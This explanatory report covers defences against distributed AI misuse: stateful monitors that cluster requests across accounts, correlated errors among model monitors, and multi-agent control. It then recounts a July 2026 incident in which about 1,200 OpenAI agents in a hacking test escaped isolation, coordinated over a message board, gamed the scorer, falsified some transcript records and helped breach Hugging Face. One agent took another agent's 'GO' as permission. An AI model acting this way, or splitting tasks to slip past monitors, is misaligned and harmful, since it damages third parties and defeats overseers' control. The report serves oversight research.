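Someone can also start a new session for each part of a task. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) sent the same two split tasks to nine models in three ways. The average success rate was 18.7% with all the parts in one message, 26% over several turns of one conversation, and 37.4% with a separate session for each part. Splitting made little difference for at least two of the models. Two tasks are also too few to say how common the problem is.

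To catch this, a monitor needs a record of what a user did in earlier sessions. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) created a test of such monitors called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. They needed questions that a weak model without safeguards could not answer and that a stronger model would refuse to answer whole. Otherwise, an attacker would have no reason to split a question up for the stronger model. Many existing questions did not meet both requirements. For example, two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of the questions in a leading dataset on dangerous knowledge.

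The researchers therefore had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 new candidates and filtered them:

1. They kept the 4,042 questions on which several strong models gave the same answer, which they treated as correct.
2. Of these, they kept the 1,227 that a Claude model refused to answer.
3. They then kept questions that weak models got wrong in at least four of five runs, which left 50 biology questions. They also made a separate set about cybersecurity.

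To test detection, the researchers split these questions into parts and did the same with biology questions that models normally answer. A monitor had to tell which parts came from which set. Its score was the AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Llama Guard 3, an ordinary safety classifier, scored 0.60 on single prompts. It scored 0.76 after training on examples of the same attacks, which a real defender might not have.

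The stateful version stores up to 30 of a user's most suspicious prompts, and a model reads them together. Compared with judging single prompts, this raised the AUC of the trained classifier only from 0.76 to 0.79, but raised that of Llama 3 70B, a much larger model, from 0.71 to 0.86. Storing prompts therefore seems to help most when the model can work out how they relate to each other.

Storing the most suspicious prompts instead of the latest ones prevents a run of ordinary questions from pushing the evidence out of storage. But false positives still rose considerably when harmful prompts were a small part of a user's history. The harmless prompts in this test were also unusually hard to tell from the harmful ones, because they came from questions about dangerous biology. Recipes and homework would be easier to tell apart from harmful prompts, but real biologists' questions could still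 cause false positives.

Isak and Dressman propose recording what a user has obtained instead of what the user appears to intend, because people can easily lie about their intentions. Experts list the components of each kind of harmful project. After every session, the system adds any new components the user obtained to that user's inventory, and it flags the user once the inventory contains a chosen fraction of a project's components. Repeated requests and harmless sessions add nothing to the inventory, so they don't weaken the evidence.

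However, the inventory never shrinks, so the system could wrongly flag frequent users. Suppose a project has five components, each of which appears independently in 1% of harmless sessions, and the system flags anyone with three. It would flag about 0.7% of harmless users after ten sessions and 74% after 100. Real components may be rarer, but an operator would still need to choose them carefully or let old entries expire, and expiry would make it easier for people to avoid detection by working slowly.

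Both designs also assume that one person has one account. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2025 paper but respond that new accounts cost money and that switching between them may leave traces. The prices of phone verification suggest that new accounts are often cheap. The traces are more promising, but a monitor can find them only by comparing accounts.

### Many accounts

In 2026, Brown and colleagues built an online stateful monitor that compares requests from all accounts as they arrive. They tested it against a split attack similar to the espionage operation that Anthropic reported. One AI model directed instances of a stronger model, each of which received only a small part of a hacking exercise. The directing model solved none of the ten hard exercises by itself, but it solved 37% to 40% with the stronger model's help.

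The monitor handles each request in five steps:

1. An ordinary single-context monitor gives the request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. A second model converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. The system compares the embedding with the average of each existing cluster. The request joins the most similar cluster, or starts a new one if none is similar enough.
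4. The cluster stores the request with its score. It ranks its contents by suspicion and discards duplicates.
5. If the request is fairly suspicious, or if its cluster has collected enough suspicious requests from other sessions, a language model reads the strongest evidence together and decides whether to refuse the request. Otherwise the request goes through.

Suppose a service refuses any request that scores above 0.8, and reviews a cluster once its five highest scores add up to at least 2.5. Five accounts each send a related request that scores 0.5. A single-context monitor would allow all five, but here the fifth request triggers a review. Like the nδ/√N calculation, this method adds up weak signals within a cluster, but it uses only the highest scores and leaves the final decision to a model. That model is instructed to treat evidence that recurs across sessions as stronger than repetition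 within one session.

The system is fast enough for live traffic because it compares each request with a limited number of cluster averages instead of every earlier conversation. It adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. Only requests that go to review have to wait for the second reading.

Brown and colleagues hid 50 attacks among records of harmless coding agents and web chats, and repeated the test five times with different harmless records.

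| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single-context | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Single-context | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Single-context | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Both monitors used the same small OpenAI model from April 2025, so the improvement came from the additional evidence, not from a better model. A newer model would probably raise both recall figures. The difference between 55% and 65.8% is only five or six of the 50 attacks, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

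Single-context monitors caught more than half of the campaigns in this test, although the paper describes them as structurally unable to identify this kind of misuse. A campaign sends many requests, and it counts as caught if even one is careless enough to be flagged. In a separate test in the same paper, a single-context monitor caught only about 20% of the distributed attacks at modest false-positive rates, so the detection rate depends heavily on the threshold and the test conditions.

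The stateful monitor's first detection also came about 30% sooner. With 100 times as much harmless traffic, the paper's measure of detection time fell from 37 harmful turns to 25. That measure counts a missed campaign as if it were caught at its end, so part of the improvement comes from missing fewer campaigns. But an attacker may still make considerable progress in 25 turns.

### Four hundred false flags

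In one of these tests, 272 harmful conversations would be mixed with 27,200 harmless ones. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, about 400 of the harmless conversations would get a refusal. Even if the monitor flagged all 272 harmful conversations, about 60% of its flags would be wrong.

Harmful conversations on a public service are probably much rarer than one in 100. If there were 100 among a million harmless ones, the same false-positive rate would produce 14,700 false flags, and fewer than 1% of flags would be correct. A false flag only causes a request to be refused, which does less harm than wrongly banning an account.

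The figures don't measure the harm to honest security workers and students. For the experiment, Brown and colleagues treated all work on hacking exercises as forbidden, although many people do these exercises to learn or to compete. The reviewing model's instructions include a warning that the policy may block legitimate defensive work. On a real service, a class working on the same exercise would resemble an attack in both subject and timing. Khilar's detectors had the same problem with harmless groups.

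### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six people spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the stateful monitor. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs. They could see the monitor's scores and clusters, which outsiders normally can't.

Brown and colleagues found that related requests sometimes ended up in separate clusters, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous examples stayed in a cluster's memory for too long, which caused false alarms. The team responded by having the monitor check several related clusters for each request and rank its stored evidence more carefully.

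The exercise also showed that the monitor could catch jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. People developing a jailbreak repeatedly tried similar versions, even after switching accounts. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often when given more related activity from other sessions, whereas more text from the same conversation helped only at first.

Brown and colleagues write that their monitor doesn't solve the problem of distributed misuse. It needs the parts of a task to be similar enough in meaning to end up in related clusters, and it performs worse as harmless traffic grows. Someone who works hard enough to hide the connection between the parts can still complete some of the task. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues found in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (November 2026) that clustering defences helped against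 leading automated attacks, but that attackers who adapted could still beat them.

### Reading a whole group's messages

A company that runs its own group of AI agents can give a monitor everything the agents write to one another, which could be a large advantage. In *Multi-Agent AI Control*, Makins, Angelini and colleagues found that when agents are monitored separately, the chance of catching any of them falls as more of them coordinate an attack.

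*Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) tested how well models can find the messages in a conversation that support a forbidden act, such as turning off monitoring. The study generated 2,520 conversations of 10, 30 or 50 messages and planted supporting messages in each. In many of them, the support came from a combination of messages. GPT-6 Astra identified exactly the planted messages in 2,516 conversations. Claude Fable 5.1 did so in all 1,779 that it answered, but refused to answer for the other 741.

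In this test, the models only had to identify which messages had contributed. In another, they also had to discover that something was wrong. That test mixed the harmful conversations with near-copies in which the names didn't match, so the facts together no longer gave a reason for the act. Astra separated the two kinds with an AUC of 0.93, and Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, did so with an AUC of 0.98. Neither raised a false alarm on the near-copies.

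The models were much worse at warning before an agent acted. In this test, the agents wrote their own messages, and Chidichimo set each monitor's threshold on neutral cases, then tested it on cases with incentives or pressure. Gemini warned of 66% of the violations and Astra of 1%. Astra's poor result was at least partly due to its threshold, since it hardly ever raised an alarm but was always right when it did. But on the planted conversations, both models were only moderately good at predicting whether the agent would go through with the act, with an AUC of 0.68. It is apparently easier to recognise what a set of messages means as a whole than to predict what an agent will do after reading them.

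Refusals are also a practical problem for a monitor. Fable refused 649 of the 4,200 requests for an advance warning. If an operator counted each refusal as an alarm, only 28% of Fable's alarms would be right. If the operator ignored refusals, nobody would check those cases.

Chidichimo also developed a method that removes messages from the record and measures how much less likely the forbidden act becomes. The method warned of 81% of the violations in the same test, and 99% of its warnings were correct. But someone has to specify which act to look for, and the method needs the internal probabilities of the model making the decision or of a similar model.

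The removals also show why blocking only the most suspicious message may not be enough. In some conversations, three messages each gave the agent sufficient reason to break the rule, so, as with copies of a banned video, blocking one could leave others that had the same effect. Removing the most important message left the violation rate at 99%, while removing the group that the method selected reduced it to 10%.

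These main tests used at most 50 messages. A monitor for hundreds of agents would probably first have to select which messages to read together, perhaps by clustering them. The model could not take into account any relevant message left out at this step, however well it analyzed the rest.

### Monitors that make the same mistakes

If a company uses the same monitor design for every agent or conversation, anything one copy misses, the others will probably miss too. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so adding a monitor from another company may not solve this.

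*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84% accurate, while the best single model was 91% accurate.

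Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, the number of effective votes is:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli used a panel of nine models from seven families, whose average correlation was 0.39 on the main set of questions. At that correlation, nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Some questions were ambiguous, but differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

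When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses used agreement among strong models as its answer key, so a few of its 50 answers may be wrong.

For two monitors, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that applies directly to missed misuse. If the monitors miss fractions p₁ and p₂ of harmful items, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

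p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful items. If their misses are independent, 1% of harmful items get past both. With a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found within model families using one method, 4.2% get past both. With 0.26, their average for models from different families, 3.3% do. Halving each monitor's miss rate to 5% would help more than using different families, since only 2.0% would get past both even with a correlation of 0.36.

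Their experiments support this. They tested pairs of models on true-or-false claims and counted how often both accepted a false one. With one way of reading the models' internal activity, both accepted 9.8% of false claims when the models came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%. Reading internal activity produced fewer shared errors than reading the models' answers, but only because it was more accurate, since the errors were no less correlated.

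These studies tested knowledge, reasoning and judgment, not the detection of misuse, so the correlations for monitors could be higher or lower. An attacker who searches for weaknesses may also find more shared errors than a random sample would contain. When monitors watch AI agents, the monitor may also resemble the model it watches. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the judge's own company, because the judges accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves.

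Suppose ten instances do the same harmful thing, each watched by a monitor that misses 10% of such acts. If the monitors' misses are independent, all ten instances escape notice once in ten billion times. With a correlation of 0.36 and the beta model used earlier for the 800 uploads, this happens about once in 240 times. If the monitors are copies that always give the same result, it happens once in ten times, and more instances give the company no better chance of noticing.

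A company watching its own agents may need to catch only one to start investigating the whole group. Unlike a service trying to keep a video offline, it therefore benefits from monitors that fail independently. Copies of one monitor also share false alarms, so if they mistake a harmless habit for misconduct, they could interrupt every agent that has it.

Monitors that use different evidence may be less likely to fail on the same cases than different models reading the same text. For example, one monitor could read an agent's actions, another could look for contact between instances, and a third could compare account records. None of these experiments measured how much this would reduce shared misses, though SynchroTrap caught many accounts that Facebook's other defences had missed.

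## The July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 AI agents coordinated

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its newest models could hack. About 1,200 of the agents taking the test found one another and cheated on it together, and about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had set up the test to keep the agents apart, and no person had told them to cooperate.

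OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter summary on 26 August. The same day, two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published their own investigation, based mainly on the agents' messages and logs.

### A shared service

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. Every agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct access to the internet. But the agents could all fetch software packages from the same internal service, and they found they could use it to leave notes for one another.

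Agents had already done this during training. On 12 May, according to OpenAI, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note asking others to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, until the notes became a message board. OpenAI erased the board in early July as a side effect of repairing the service. Less than a day after the tests resumed, agents were leaving notes again. On the evening of 8 July, one agent asked for help with a task it had concluded was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on what became the main board.

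METR counted over 70,000 messages and files on that board by the end of 13 July, or almost 60 per participating agent. Those agents were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed online, and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, agents got confidential data from one of the company's servers, and that afternoon they began running their own commands on its systems. They eventually ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90% of them took part.

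The attack slowed at about 01:30 on 12 July, when many of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. Nobody has explained why they stopped, but METR thinks some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate.

### Impossible tasks and long runs

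Before the incident, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test, but OpenAI found that they accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a task that some model had solved.

According to METR, ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken using the intended flaw, which would be at least 269 tasks. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so models may have solved some of those tasks in other ways.

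The 93% figure reflects both how hard the tasks were and how long agents spent on them. OpenAI gave some agents far more room to reason than its customers get, and those agents were more likely to use the board. An agent can stop once it solves its task, so one with an impossible task can keep searching its surroundings for days.

The agents spent much of their effort trying to get past a check that didn't exist. Within hours of the board's first message, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also read their logs and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't do this, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting their flags, but they spent days looking for ways to fool it.

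This was also the main reason for the attack on Hugging Face. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. According to the model's labels, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 gave helping the group as a reason. METR didn't have time to check these labels in detail.

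Unclear instructions don't seem to have caused the incident. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI hadn't disclosed the exact prompt. But METR reports that the instructions clearly limited agents to the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

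OpenAI attributes the message boards to its models having learned to work together. It trains them to share work through a collaboration tool, and in rare cases during training, agents without the tool found other ways to communicate. Typically, one agent left a note in a shared system as a memory aid, and another found it and inferred that other agents were present. Training then rewarded some of this behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious kinds, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

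This explanation is plausible, particularly because the internal model was trained while the first board existed. But the explanation comes from OpenAI's own review of its training records, and METR's investigation didn't cover training.

### Jobs, orders and refusals

Agents with shared goals can act alike without communicating, as the simulated propaganda agents did, but the messages in this incident show agents giving one another work. One agent with a large budget took over the notes of an earlier agent that had the same task, then divided the research on fooling the scorer among hundreds of others. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Agents that received its assignments often passed parts of them on. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that began with this coordinator.

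The agents also developed rules for shared equipment. An agent could ask the others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, an agent waited for another agent that had gone silent, announced a countdown and took over the work only when no agent objected. In another, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes and went ahead when none arrived. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents adopted digital signatures so that others could verify who had written a message.

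Some agents gave up their own chances of success to help the group. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. Several agreed after reasoning that the results would help many others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to agree.

OpenAI describes one agent that paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because it reasoned that its instructions didn't cover this. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued. The second agent had no authority to give permission, and the first didn't check whether it did.

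Other agents declined to join because they judged the attack unethical. Within the group, one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset from a hacked system, but dropped the idea after another vetoed it as social engineering. METR found no agent that tried to alert a person. Between three and six considered it, and their reasons for not doing so included that it wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it.

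The coordination was less effective than one might expect from the number of agents. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. By 13 July they still had no general way to fool the scorer, and METR found it hard to tell how much of the cooperation had helped and how much had distracted them.

### Warnings before the break-in

People and security systems at OpenAI noticed parts of this activity several times.

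| Date in 2026 | What they noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know the board existed |
| 27 June | A security tool detected a scan of the internal network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
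| 4 and 5 July | Heavy traffic from agents knocked out the shared service, and responders found signs that someone had gained administrator control | OpenAI rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity involving the service's credentials | OpenAI began stopping the runs that day and linked them to Hugging Face the next |

The June alert is the hardest to explain as a failure of detection, because a tool raised the alarm and staff correctly worked out that agents were communicating and using the shared service to reach other parts of the network. Staff then let the run continue. About a week later, the leaders responding to the outage didn't understand what the communication meant, although colleagues had already seen it twice. They fixed the weaknesses they had found in the service, but the agents found others.

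Press accounts treated these events as missed chances. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) says that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) says that the company saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. OpenAI's report links the decision to continue to the June alert, not the May sighting. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its summary uses "should" instead of "could".

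A later report suggests that some OpenAI staff had identified the problem in advance. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, relays a New York Times investigation into emails that two employees sent to executives months earlier, warning that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to release the models on time, and according to the employees, no extra security measures followed. Marcus is a harsh critic who wants OpenAI's management replaced, but the Times had seen the emails.

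Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. By 19 July, agents running on a different internal model had found material left behind by the earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to the shared service. The alert that finally stopped them came from a tool that checked for unusual credential use, not from a monitor that read the agents' reasoning or actions.

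### Whether the group evaded a monitor

The group had no AI monitor to evade. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, and it used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. It had also turned off the safeguards that customers' requests pass through, to measure the models' full hacking ability.

A monitor would probably have found the agents suspicious even if it judged them one at a time. After the incident, OpenAI ran its production reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions, on some of the agents' logs. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. OpenAI also says its current reasoning monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Both systems can work on one agent at a time, so by OpenAI's account the failures were in coverage and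 escalation, not in judging each agent separately.

METR's evidence supports the same conclusion. The agents in July could read the board and often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, whereas the instances of Claude in the espionage campaign saw only their own small jobs. The July agents divided the work, but many of the parts were openly harmful. A monitor that read the group's messages together might have shown who was coordinating the attack and how far it had spread, but such a monitor probably wasn't needed to notice that something was wrong.

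With about 700 attackers, a monitor would also have had many chances to catch one. Its misses would probably have been correlated, though, because most of the agents ran on the same model and had similar tasks. One good alert could have led staff to the message board and from there to the other agents using it.

### The company's own tests

OpenAI ran these tests itself after the event, and it describes the one on its production reviewer as preliminary. It doesn't report how many runs it tested or a false-positive rate. False alarms are a particular problem in a hacking test because even an honest agent breaks into software. OpenAI's production safeguards against dangerous hacking would have flagged risky ExploitGym answers as unsafe, partly because the assigned work is itself hacking. A useful monitor for such a test has to distinguish attacks on the assigned target from other attacks.

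Hindsight may also have improved the results. When OpenAI searched its old logs, it adjusted its monitor to catch more of the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the present monitor includes those adjustments, OpenAI tested it on the same case it had used to improve it. The test would still show that the agents' reasoning contained enough evidence to raise an alarm, but it would be a less reliable guide to how the monitor would perform against a group that misbehaved in a new way.

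An alert "more than a day" ahead might not have protected everyone. The agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face early on 11 July, but about 44 hours earlier they had broken into an application that another company was running on Modal, a cloud computing service. An alert 30 hours before the Hugging Face breach, for example, would have come too late to prevent that break-in.

An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June nobody stopped the run. Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The June alarm was real, so the new rule would have called for a pause if the alarm had counted as one of the most severe. OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

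### Falsified records

A monitor that reads logs depends on their accuracy, and the two investigations reached different conclusions about whether the logs were accurate. METR found that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%, contained a false record of something the agent had done on its computer. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see.

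OpenAI's monitors may have read a different log, or OpenAI may not have counted these cases. But METR worked from transcripts that OpenAI had supplied, and it guessed that a model checking for cheating would have used the same ones. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, so it couldn't address the difference.

The false entries METR found were small, obvious experiments, and the same transcripts showed the agents preparing them. The agents also didn't tamper with their reasoning. They were trying to fool the automated scorer and apparently assumed that it wouldn't read their reasoning. METR found only rare and weak signs that any of them wanted to hide from people. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning would therefore probably still have worked, while one that saw only their recorded actions would have been easier to fool.

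OpenAI's results come from agents that often described their misconduct openly in their reasoning, which limits how far the results apply to other cases. METR also can't rule out more skilful tampering, because a better forgery would have been harder to find. Its first AI search for deception missed the false records, and the investigators found them only on their last visit.

### Six days with the logs

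The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. They had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or its planned fixes. METR's report therefore offers no independent check on the claim that existing monitors would have caught the agents, and it doesn't cover the warnings in May or the events of 19 July.

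The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask the company for data, so their conclusions depended heavily on what it gave them. By the end of their second visit, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated to contain roughly 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, they received about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. To check whether this larger set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the set for the agents that had written them. They found the exact action behind 93 messages and a likely author for six more. METR estimates that it had slightly over 90% of the activity on the board.

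OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it limited the investigators to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says the cuts contained nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It acknowledges that it wanted companies to keep inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its findings, but the report's tone may be gentler than that of an investigator who didn't need the company's permission.

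The investigators depended most heavily on AI. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, including errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. METR found no case in which the model lied, but isn't confident that it would have noticed one.

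The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, under a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst's write-up didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second AI analyst review the write-up, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the board had approved the change.
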